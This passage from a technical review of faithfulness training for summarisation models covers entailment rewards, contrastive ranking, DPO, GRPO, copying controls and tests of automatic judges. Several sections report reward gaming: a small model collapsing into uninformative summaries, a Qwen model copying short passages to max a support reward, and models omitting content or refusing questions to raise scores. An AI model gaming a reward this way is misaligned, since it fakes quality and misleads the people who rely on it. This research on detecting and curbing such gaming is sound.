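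| Training | Accepted by classifier | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Copy rate | Density | Words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 41.1 | 45.3 | 68.9% | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 20.7 |
| Control tokens | 71.6% | 43.3 | 45.2 | 69.8% | 0.82 | 20.9 |
| Entailment reward, strong regularisation | 83.2% | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72.1% | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak regularisation | 94.7% | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 |

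With weak regularisation, the share of summaries the classifier accepted rose by 31 percentage points, but ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points and the average summary lost four words. Strong regularisation raised that share by 19 percentage points and lowered ROUGE-1 by only half a point. The temperature also changed between the two versions, so the difference isn't due to the KL penalty alone. In separate tests on validation data, a smaller α and a higher temperature each raised the entailment rate and lowered ROUGE.

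Q², a question-based measure similar to QuestEval, also rose, although it wasn't part of the reward. The copy rate increased by six points, but density stayed below 1, so the model was mostly reusing single words from the article rather than whole passages. Copying more doesn't guarantee a high score. FactPegasus, an earlier system, had a copy rate of 78.3%, but the classifier accepted only 62.0% of its summaries.

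In a human evaluation, three raters judged each of 100 test summaries per system. They answered yes or no on whether the summary was understandable, whether the article supported everything in it (attribution), whether it captured a main idea of the article (salience), and whether it avoided unnecessary details (conciseness).

| Text | Understandable | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
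| XSum references | 99.3% | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary training | 99.0% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered data | 96.3% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Entailment reward, strong regularisation | 98.0% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, weak regularisation | 98.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

Attribution doubled with weak regularisation, and the summaries remained as easy to understand. The published margins of error, about five points for the last three columns, are probably too small because they treat the three ratings of each summary as independent. But the 29-point gain is far larger than any plausible correction to those margins.

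The gains in salience and conciseness are harder to interpret. Raters had instructions to reject a summary on salience if it contradicted the article so badly that the main idea was lost, so better fidelity could raise salience directly. Conciseness favours shorter summaries. The four questions didn't cover whether a summary had lost useful details, so the ratings don't measure content coverage beyond the main idea. That may not matter much for a one-sentence news summary, but it would for a longer one.

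Filtering had little effect on human ratings, probably because the classifier was too lenient. It accepted 60% of the training references, while people found only 23.6% of the test references fully supported. If the two sets are similar, more than half of the references that passed the filter still contained something unsupported. Reinforcement learning with the same classifier worked better. The reward is a graded probability rather than a yes or no, so the model could still increase its reward by making an accepted summary safer. The classifier also scored the model's own mistakes, which never appear in a filtered dataset.

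### How the summaries changed

To see what the strongly regularised model had learned, Roit and colleagues sampled 200 validation articles and saved the model's summaries every 4,000 training steps. They studied 60 cases in which the classifier's output changed between consecutive versions of a summary, usually from not entailed to entailed. The main claim and the people involved mostly stayed the same. In 27 cases the model dropped a detail, and in 13 it replaced a specific detail with a more general one. For example, two astronauts who "landed in Florida" in one version "returned to Earth" in the next. In 16 cases the summary made a different claim, and in eight it replaced one person or detail with another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

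Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving out content, as one would expect from a reward for precision. The analysis didn't cover the weakly regularised version, which may have relied on omission even more, since its summaries became 18% shorter, compared with 7% for the strongly regularised version.

The remaining errors in the weakly regularised version were mostly small additions. In 39 of its 100 summaries, most raters found something unsupported, and in 28 of these the problem was local, such as an added name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, so the reward did not discourage the additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier sometimes relied on facts it had learned in training instead of the article.

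### Why a lower ROUGE score can be harmless

A model that stops guessing the unsupported details in XSum's references will lose some ROUGE matches even if its summaries improve.

A rough calculation suggests that ROUGE fell because the summaries became shorter, while the share of their words that matched the reference barely changed. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports an average of 23 words in an XSum reference. At that length, the ROUGE-1 scores imply that a typical summary shared about 10.1 words with its reference after ordinary training and 8.5 after weakly regularised reinforcement learning, or 47% and 48% of the summary's words.

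We can't tell from the calculation whether the missing words were true. The human ratings suggest that many weren't, because attribution doubled while salience also rose. Results on other datasets support this. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries, the classifier accepted 94.1% of the summaries after ordinary training and 99.4% after weakly regularised training on the posts, while ROUGE-1 barely changed (from 36.8 to 36.6).

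In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) used an entailment model to steer a 1-billion-parameter language model as it generated summaries. ROUGE-L fell from 14.4 to 13.6 on XSum but rose from 18.9 to 19.8 on CNN/DailyMail, whose references are generally more faithful. With larger models, ROUGE-L hardly changed on CNN/DailyMail. A drop in ROUGE is therefore weak evidence of worse summaries on XSum, but stronger evidence on a dataset with reliable references.

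### Small models and the cost of training

Roit and colleagues also ran the strongly regularised method on models with 220 million and 770 million parameters. Models of all three sizes achieved much higher entailment rates, but the 220-million-parameter model did so by writing summaries about half as long as the references. The average length of the two larger models' summaries changed only slightly.

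The smallest model's collapse into uninformative summaries is reward gaming, which the KL penalty failed to prevent. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger policy can satisfy both parts of the reward at once, and that a larger starting model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which raises the penalty for writing them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because the policy and the starting model were always the same size. All three sizes also used the same training settings, which may not have suited the smallest. Another 220-million-parameter version, trained with weaker regularisation, averaged 17.7 words per summary, so a small model doesn't always collapse.

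Each training run of the large model took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the main search for good settings required 24 runs.

### Ranking summaries by fidelity

Contrastive reward learning uses automatic fidelity scores without making the model write new summaries throughout training. Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, generated several candidate summaries per article in advance and ranked them with an automatic metric. Unlike Cao and Wang's contrastive method, this needs no specially constructed wrong summaries. If S₁ is the best candidate, S₂ the next best and so on, the loss is

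$$L_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

f is a summary's log-probability, adjusted for its length, and λ is 1. Suppose that there are two candidates and that f is −1.2 for the more faithful one and −0.8 for the other. The loss is 1.4, and it reaches zero only when the model scores the faithful summary at least 1 higher than the other. Only the ranking matters, so a badly scaled metric does less harm here than in reinforcement learning. Chern and colleagues added this loss to the maximum-likelihood loss with a weight of 100, and trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset.

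Two fidelity metrics, BARTScore and DAE, were compared with ROUGE as the basis for ranking. BARTScore is the log-probability that a pretrained model assigns to the summary given the article. DAE scores the grammatical relations between words and uses the score of the least supported one. For each version, one expert annotator judged 100 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 200 from XSum, and scored their relevance from 1 to 5.

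| Ranking metric | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Relevance | ROUGE-1 | XSum: faithful | Relevance | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | 76% | 4.17 | 45.8 | 38% | 3.25 | 47.3 |
| BARTScore | 99% | 3.96 | 41.1 | 51% | 3.50 | 41.9 |
| DAE | 99% | 4.04 | 42.2 | 50% | 3.29 | 44.4 |

Training with either fidelity metric made the summaries more faithful and changed their relevance little. On XSum, the fall in ROUGE may be harmless for the reasons given above. It is harder to dismiss on CNN/DailyMail, because its references are mostly excerpts from the article and relevance also fell slightly. The near-perfect fidelity could be partly due to copying, which Chern and colleagues didn't measure.

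None of the experiments covered here directly compares contrastive reward learning with reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is from Roit and colleagues. Their raters judged 38.3% of summaries from a strongly regularised 220-million-parameter model to be fully supported, compared with 28.3% for Cao and Wang's system. But Cao and Wang's system learned from artificial errors and its own low-confidence summaries rather than from a fidelity metric's rankings.

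### Later methods for large language models

Much of the work since 2025 has addressed the weaknesses of a single entailment score, one of which is that it is available only once the summary is complete. Harary and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter classifier to judge unfinished text. Such text counts as supported if some sensible continuation of it would be supported. Given the table about Michael Dahlquist, "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from" passes, but adding "California" makes it fail. If the classifier gives a possible next word a probability p of being supported that is below 0.5, the program adds λ log(p/(1 − p)) to the word's raw score. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, this divides the word's weight by nine.

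On XSum, this raised the share of supported sentences from 76.2% to 82.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly above the 81.5% achieved by an unassisted 8-billion-parameter one. An automatic measure of fluency hardly changed. Generation took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long, but the summariser needed no further training. Harary and colleagues propose using the classifier to reward individual words in reinforcement learning, which would make Roit and colleagues' reward more precise.

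Another problem is that the method needs a large, reliable classifier. Ye and colleagues tried using metric scores directly as rewards, but training often collapsed when the model or the metric was small. They switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For each article, they took two similar summaries from the model and scored them with two metrics that take little compute. They kept the pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary, which discarded about 30% of the pairs.

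Training on these pairs never collapsed, even with BART, which has only 406 million parameters. On XSum, BART's score on AlignScore, a fidelity metric not used in training, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while ROUGE-L fell from 36.4 to 33.9. In the version with the most similar summary pairs, combining the two metrics helped only when they had to agree on each pair. Without that filter, training with both metrics gave a score of 78.5, slightly worse than training with the better one alone. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had less room to improve and rose from 86.1 to 88.7.

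These gains also came with some loss of detail. When Ye and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare overall quality, it ranked the starting model's summaries higher in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, often because they were more detailed. Training on general human preferences instead reduced factual consistency. On TL;DR, it lowered AlignScore, which measures that consistency, for all three models tested, including a drop from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART.

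Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, avoided entailment classifiers in training by using questions with known answers. The model reads a passage and writes both a long answer and a short one. It earns one reward if the short answer is correct, another if it can find the correct answer from its long answer alone, and a third for following the required format. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output's reward with the average for several outputs to the same prompt.

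Although the training included no summarisation, the share of XSum summaries with no unsupported statements rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and GPT-4o's rating of the summaries' quality rose from 70.9 to 85.8. The reward for the long answer was crucial. With ordinary GRPO on short answers, the model learned to copy fragments even when asked for a summary, and its quality rating averaged 23.5 across three long-form tasks, compared with 79.7 for the full method.

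*HARPO* (2026) also uses GRPO, but combines a reward for grounding with one for good writing. The writing reward depends on whether a separate model judges the text to be grounded, so good style can't simply compensate for hallucination, although that model can be wrong.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested whether a KL penalty is enough to stop a current model from gaming a support reward. The task was to answer questions at length from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that a classifier found supported. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model:

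| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Refusals | Answers matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |

Without the penalty, the model earned almost the maximum reward by copying short passages. The penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the model wrote shorter answers and refused more than twice as many questions. Pham and colleagues therefore scored each sentence separately, giving credit only if the passages supported it, less than half of its words were copied, and the question alone didn't imply it. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The copying test detects only matching runs of at least five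 words, so a close paraphrase of the source still counts as the model's own writing.

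## Comparisons that hold the amount of copying constant

The copying that Pham and colleagues observed is a problem for evaluation as well as for training. Copying alone can raise a fidelity score, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at describing the source in its own words.

Copying has a large effect on the error rate. Pham and colleagues applied their test for copying to the 131,087 sentences in RAGTruth, a dataset of language-model answers in which people marked the errors. Errors occurred in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying and 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

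*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) shows that even a summary made of sentences copied from the source can change the source's meaning. Suppose an article says "The mayor resigned. The deputy took over. She promised new elections." A summary that copies only the first and last sentences attributes the deputy's promise to the mayor.

### A control curve

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed comparing each method with a model that copies just as much but has had no special training for fidelity. They sorted the Gigaword headlines by copy rate, split them into four groups of roughly equal size, and trained a separate BART model on each group as a control. They trained a fifth model, the baseline, on all the data. Three crowd workers judged whether the article supported each of 200 headlines per model.

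They also tested loss truncation, which ignores the training examples with the highest loss, and a method that trains only on the reference words that the DAE metric classifies as supported.

| Model | Copy rate | Judged faithful | Control at the same copy rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control, lowest copy rates | 50.3% | 71.8% | | |
| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | | |
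| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | | |
| Control, highest copy rates | 86.9% | 89.2% | | |
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |

The last two columns come from drawing straight lines between neighbouring controls. Between the upper two, fidelity rises by 2.5 points while the copy rate rises by 13.3, or about 0.19 points of fidelity per point of copying. Loss truncation has a copy rate 5.9 points above the lower of these two controls, so a control with the same copy rate would have a fidelity score of about 86.7 + 5.9 × 0.19 = 87.8.

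Neither method beats the control. A developer could have got the same fidelity on Gigaword by training BART on headlines that copy more from the source text.

On Gigaword, the curve that Ladhak and colleagues report doesn't support their further conclusion that most of the improvement over the baseline comes from extra copying. Loss truncation raised copying by 3.4 points over the baseline. At the curve's local slope, that accounts for about 0.6 points of the 3.8-point gain in fidelity, and even the average slope of the whole curve accounts for only 1.6. For DAE training, the local slope accounts for 0.4 points of a 3.0-point gain. Most of both gains came from closing the gap between the baseline and the control, and a higher average copy rate doesn't explain that gap.

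Uneven copying might explain the gain. Because the curve flattens, a model that copies heavily for some articles and lightly for others will score worse than one that copies the same amount on average but does so evenly. If a system used the highest-copying control for 70% of articles and the lowest-copying one for the other 30%, its copy rate would match the baseline's and its fidelity would be about 84.1%, close to the baseline's 83.3%. Loss truncation drops references that are hard to predict, probably including many with little copying, so it may have made the model's copying more even. In that case the gain would still be related to copying, but the average copy rate wouldn't show it.

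The highest-copying control also learned from cleaner data, because a headline made mostly of the article's own words is less likely to contain an invented fact. With only 200 articles, each fidelity score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on how closely the three judges agree, so the differences of −0.6 and −1.2 could easily be due to chance.

The other dataset was WikiHow, which pairs paragraphs from how-to articles with one-sentence summaries. The paper's list of control results appears to swap the WikiHow columns for copy rate and fidelity. It gives the baseline a copy rate of 88.3% and a fidelity of 82.5%, but a later table reverses the two numbers, and the table that compares the methods agrees with the later one. With the columns corrected, the controls have copy rates of 67.8%, 76.2%, 80.4% and 91.1%, and fidelity scores of 81.3%, 85.3%, 87.6% and 90.2%.

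On this corrected curve, loss truncation is 0.9 points below the control and DAE training is 0.3 points above it. Loss truncation gained only 0.9 points over the baseline, and extra copying can account for about 0.5 of them. The paper's explanation therefore fits loss truncation better here, but the gain is very small. The baseline's fidelity is 88.3% in one table and 86.9% in another, a bigger difference than the gain. Length also complicates the comparison. The WikiHow summaries with the most copying average 5.5 words and those with the least average 7.6, and a shorter summary has fewer chances to be wrong. The Gigaword groups hardly differ in length.

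The slopes also provide a rough check on the entailment reward of Roit and colleagues, which raised the copy rate on XSum by six points and human-rated fidelity by 29. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword curve, a six-point rise in copying would account for less than five points of fidelity.

### Systems above the curve

A system can be more faithful than the baseline while copying less. Ladhak and colleagues showed this by using the human judgments to pick the most faithful of the four controls' headlines for each article, preferring less copying. The selected headlines had a fidelity of 98.0% and a copy rate of only 63.6%. The result is an upper limit, because the same judgments selected and scored the headlines. Still, for nearly every article, at least one of the four controls wrote a headline that the judges accepted.

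For a practical version, they fine-tuned a classifier, FactCC, on the human judgments. The system chose the summary with the least copying among those that scored above a threshold. On Gigaword, it reached 84.2% fidelity at a copy rate of 64.6%, about 2.5 points above the control. The gain on WikiHow was about 1.2 points. A stricter threshold on Gigaword raised fidelity to 88.0% and the copy rate to 79.9%, but a control at that copy rate would score 87.9%. The selector's advantage therefore almost disappears at the copy rates where the two training methods operate. The selector also needs four summarisers and several hundred human-labelled summaries.

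Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, report a single model above the Gigaword curve. They first trained it to write a sentence that had been removed from a web page. They automatically chose sentences that overlapped heavily with the rest of the page and that FactCC judged consistent with it. Before fine-tuning on summaries, they automatically replaced or deleted names in the reference summaries that didn't occur in the article. Fine-tuning also used a contrastive loss that pulled the representation of an article towards its corrected summary and away from versions with the wrong names.

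FactPegasus was placed on the curve using the same Gigaword articles and rating form as Ladhak and colleagues. The comparison is not exact, because all the controls were BART models with 406 million parameters, while FactPegasus has 175 million and its own pretraining. Its position could partly reflect this different starting model. Controls trained from the FactPegasus starting model would show whether it does.

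The FactPegasus ablations suggest that cleaning the references mattered most. On XSum, correcting names lowered the share of words that DAE flagged as errors from 12.3% to 6.1%, while the contrastive loss alone lowered it only to 11.5%. People judged 39.7% of the final model's summaries factual, compared with 24.7% for a BART model of similar size. Informativeness was slightly lower (58.7% against 61.3%), but not statistically significantly so. These ratings don't control for copying, and FactPegasus copies heavily on XSum.

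### Varying the copying in one trained model

Dreyer and colleagues found a way to change the amount of copying without training separate controls. While the model generates a summary, their program multiplies the summary's probability by a penalty for every run of words copied from the source:

$$\lambda_h(l) = 2^{-l^2/h^2}$$

l is the length of the run in words and h sets the strength. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by 16. Two separate runs of four divide it only by 4, because the penalty is meant to fall hardest on long, recognisable passages. Dividing by λ instead of multiplying rewards copying.

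The MINT score measures abstractiveness, the opposite of copying. It is one minus the harmonic mean of five shares. Four are the shares of the summary's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that occur in the source. The fifth is the length of the longest sequence of words, adjacent or not, that both texts have in the same order, divided by the summary's length. This share detects copying even after light editing. In one example, changing two words in a copied passage of 15 left only 4 of its 12 four-word runs intact, but 13 words were still in order.

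The experiment used BART models trained on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Multi-News, which pairs clusters of articles with summaries by professional editors. One Multi-News model took up to 800 words of each cluster as input and another up to 500. Different penalties and rewards gave 17 settings. For each setting, crowd workers judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries, giving the 10,200 judgments. In a check on seven smaller sets of summaries, the workers' average ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of professional news editors.

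Each cell in the middle columns gives abstractiveness, then fidelity.

| Training data | Strongest reward for copying | No adjustment | Strongest penalty | Fidelity at 50% abstractiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail | 9.7 / 94.8 | 17.6 / 91.2 | 70.8 / 76.7 | 84.4 |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 26.8 / 82.2 | 37.0 / 73.5 | 76.2 / 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 33.6 / 73.5 | 45.9 / 66.5 | 79.7 / 46.5 | 64.4 |
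| XSum | 55.8 / 53.7 | 80.8 / 45.3 | 88.3 / 40.7 | 56.7 |

Less copying reduced fidelity in every model, but at different rates. Across the full range, fidelity fell by an average of 0.30 points for each point of abstractiveness gained on CNN/DailyMail and 0.58 points on Multi-News with 800 words.

The last column holds copying constant by using a straight trend line for each model to estimate its faithfulness at the same abstractiveness. The CNN/DailyMail model is still 28 points more faithful than the XSum model, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference. The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation, since that model never went below 55.8% abstractiveness, and the two models also summarize different articles. The comparison between the two Multi-News models is cleaner, and the one that read more of the input was 4.5 points more faithful. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to references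 that mention facts from the part of the input that was cut off, which teach the model to invent.

Systems that copy similar amounts can also differ greatly in fidelity. On CNN/DailyMail, BART and an older system called BottomUp had abstractiveness scores of 16.8% and 17.2%, but people judged 91.2% of BART's sentences faithful and 67.3% of BottomUp's. *FEQA* reports a similar gap in human ratings between BertSum and BottomUp, which wrote sentences with about the same share of new three-word sequences (39% and 42%) but had fidelity scores of 95.0% and 64.2%.

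### The weight in an adjusted score

Dreyer and colleagues also combined fidelity F and abstractiveness A in one score:

$$\mu = \frac{\phi F + A}{\phi + 1}$$

They set φ to 2, so one point of fidelity counts as much as two points of abstractiveness. They acknowledge that no weight is correct in advance, and follow a convention of giving the more important measure double weight. In their view, fidelity is more important because errors can harm society, whereas abstractiveness is a desirable matter of style.

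With a fidelity weight of φ = 2, the score can rank a much less accurate summariser higher. On CNN/DailyMail, the version with the strongest reward for copying gets 5% of its sentences wrong and scores (2 × 94.8 + 9.7)/3 = 66.5, while the version with the strongest penalty gets 23% wrong and scores 74.7. The order reverses only if φ is above about 3.4. At φ = 2, copying less raises a model's score whenever fidelity falls by less than half a point for each point of abstractiveness gained, as it does on CNN/DailyMail.

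Few readers would accept that many errors for the sake of fresh wording, but readers may still want some paraphrase. When people compared ordinary CNN/DailyMail summaries with ones written under a moderate penalty (h = 4), 46.5% found the penalised version more informative and 36.5% the ordinary one, although fidelity fell from 91.2% to 87.0%. On XSum and Multi-News, slightly more people found the ordinary version more informative. Comparing systems at equal abstractiveness avoids having to decide how many errors are acceptable in return for more paraphrase.

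### Copying controls for large language models

With current models, the closest counterpart to these controls comes from Pham and colleagues, who separate copied sentences from those the model wrote itself. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the source supports, the share of all sentences supported is

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

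For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, s_c was 95.8% and s_a was 84.7%. Copying another tenth of the sentences would raise the reward by 1.1 points without making the model's own sentences more reliable. Copying everything would raise it only to 95.8%. The GRPO-trained model, which copied most of its text, reached 98.9%, so it must also have changed in other ways, perhaps by choosing safer passages to copy.

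One control matches the answers in each DPO training pair so that both copy about equally, because the better-supported answer otherwise often copies more. Training on ordinary pairs raised the reward from 87.1% to 94.6% and the share of copied text from 38.8% to 53.4%. With matched pairs, the reward reached only 90.4%, so matching removed more than half of the gain. Copying still rose, to 44.9%.

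Another control is to score only the sentences the model wrote itself. A language model not used in training judged these sentences across 20 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary support rewards lowered their median error rate by 31% to 36%, compared with 38% for the method that gives no credit for copying. Training on support therefore does more than teach copying. But a model can also lower this error rate by leaving out the sentences most likely to be wrong, and the ordinary rewards nearly always led to more copying, shorter or emptier answers, or more refusals.

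Even with this control, some gains could still come from close paraphrasing, which the copying test doesn't detect. Among self-written sentences, the reward's classifier accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a sentence in the source and 74.8% of the third that least resembled one. In 17 of the 20 combinations, though, training with the method that gives no credit for copying reduced near-copies.

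Other researchers treat copying as the solution, including Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They compared six language models on RAGTruth and found fewer hallucinations in those that copied more. They then used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copied heavily. With only 365 training examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 92.8% of questions correctly on FaithEval, where the passage contradicts what the model has learned, compared with 80.2% for the best earlier method. The gain may not come from copying itself, because the preferred answers also ended with the correct conclusion, while some of the rejected answers ended with a wrong one.

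An earlier experiment on long scientific summaries suggests the opposite. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) tested contrastive training in which the good examples copied much more than the bad ones. Fidelity rose by 0.131 on a combined automatic measure, about the same as the average rise of 0.133 across all the ways of choosing examples, so rewarding copying more strongly didn't improve fidelity further.

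*BLooP* (2026) steers a language model towards word pairs from the source as it generates text, accepting some extra copying in return for fidelity. On CNN/DailyMail, its Llama summaries contained 2.0% of the words that appeared in the references but not in the articles, down from 4.0%. The share of the summaries' new words that matched the reference stayed about the same (4.9%, from 4.8%), which *BLooP* interprets as a sign of selective copying. But matching a reference is a weak test of fidelity, and it doesn't show whether the summaries are more faithful than others with equal copying.

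The best amount of copying depends partly on whether the reader intends to check the answer. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people rate answers that ranged from bare excerpts to free writing by GPT-4, all starting from the same source material. Moving from excerpts to free writing raised perceived usefulness by up to 200%, but cut the share of properly cited sentences by up to half, and people took up to three times as long to verify the citations.

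## Testing the automatic judges, and training against them

Checking text against its source by hand is slow, so most of the experiments described so far used an automatic judge, such as an entailment classifier or a question-based metric, to measure fidelity, to supply the reward, or both. A judge can be accurate enough to compare systems and still fail as a reward. The classifier that Roit and colleagues used as a reward accepted 94.7% of the summaries from their weakly regularised model, while human raters found only 56.6% fully supported.

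### Agreement with people on older models

For *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), three crowd workers judged every sentence of 2,250 summaries, written by five models for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum. The workers also sorted the errors into three types. Frame errors get a name, an action or a circumstance wrong. Discourse errors link statements wrongly, for example through a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. The remaining errors are statements that can't be checked against the article, usually because they add something to it. On a small sample, the majority verdicts agreed closely with an expert's (kappa of 0.86).

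By these verdicts, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error. A gap that large can make a useless judge look good. Suppose that a judge gives every CNN/DailyMail summary 0.9 and every XSum summary 0.3, simply because the first group copies more. Its scores would have a correlation of about 0.5 with the human verdicts, although they couldn't separate a right summary from a wrong one within either dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the average differences between datasets and between systems:

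| Metric | Both datasets | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore precision, against the article | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC (entailment) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE (entailment) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1, against the reference | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS (questions) | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA (questions) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

All of these correlations are low. On XSum, the rank correlations for FactCC and DAE are higher, at 0.25 and 0.28, so those two metrics rank summaries somewhat better than the table suggests.

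The metrics also missed different errors. Neither question-based metric detected discourse errors. FactCC was best at detecting frame errors but barely detected discourse errors, even though its training data included sentences with swapped pronouns. DAE, which checks the grammatical relations between words, was the best of the group on discourse errors. On CNN/DailyMail, both entailment metrics worked better on summaries from older models than on those from pretrained ones.

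Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, examined that last problem by combining nine sets of human judgments and sorting the summaries by the age of the model. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: supported summaries that the judge accepts, and unsupported ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for CNN/DailyMail:

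| Judge | Oldest models | Early Transformers | BART, T5 and PEGASUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| DAE (entailment) | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval (questions) | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

Most errors in the older summaries were obvious, such as garbled repetition, and a test set full of such errors overstates how well a judge will do on better text. There was no such steady decline on XSum. The best judge of the newest summaries there was DAE (73.1%), which was trained on human labels from XSum. No judge was best on both datasets.

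QuestEval was also the main automatic measure in Cao and Wang's contrastive experiments. On XSum, it detected only a third of the summaries whose sole error was a misused name or other noun phrase from the article. Differences of a fraction of a point in QuestEval scores are therefore weak evidence, and the experiments' human ratings deserve more weight.

Human labels aren't fully reliable either. Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries that the FRANK workers and Maynez and colleagues' annotators had labelled differently, and had to resolve the disagreements by hand.

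### Language models as judges

Large language models make subtler errors than BART did. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten language models and kept the passages on which popular judges disagreed most. The best judge, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58% against human annotators' labels. This low score is partly due to the selection. If two judges give opposite verdicts on every summary, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies must average 50%.

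Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared judges on this dataset, excluding its ambiguous cases, and on easier datasets. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy in assessing whole summaries. RAGTruth contains answers by language models, and the AggreFact column covers only summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS.

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
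| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters | 72.7% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 63.3% |

AlignScore did better on the RAGTruth summaries when another model first split them into separate claims (67.9%). A different prompt raised o3-mini to 68.8% on FaithBench. The largest improvement, to a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, came from showing o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them. Tamber and colleagues designed this method for ranking language models on a fixed set of articles. Using it as a reward would require annotated summaries of every training article.

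GPT-5 does better without such help. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had two specialists label 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other language models. As a judge, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and found 71% of the unsupported sentences. DeepSeek-V3 found 21%, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck found 26%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since it was one of five models the researchers used to check the labels for mistakes.

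Even a judge with these rates raises too many false alarms when errors are rare. A balanced accuracy of 82.5% with 71% of errors found means that GPT-5 correctly accepted 94% of the supported sentences. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, of which 60 are unsupported, about the rate that Ding and colleagues found in GPT-5's own summaries. A judge with those rates would flag 43 of the 60, but also 56 of the other 940. More than half of the penalties in training would then fall on supported sentences, and that share would grow as the generator made fewer errors.

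Some disagreements between judges and people have no right answer. One article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a green jacket, and a summary says that Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament. Anyone who knows golf will accept the summary, but the article alone doesn't support it. Ding and colleagues put such sentences, about 9% of the total, in a separate category and left them out of the accuracy figures above. Every language model they tested had trouble recognising these sentences and mostly treated them as supported.

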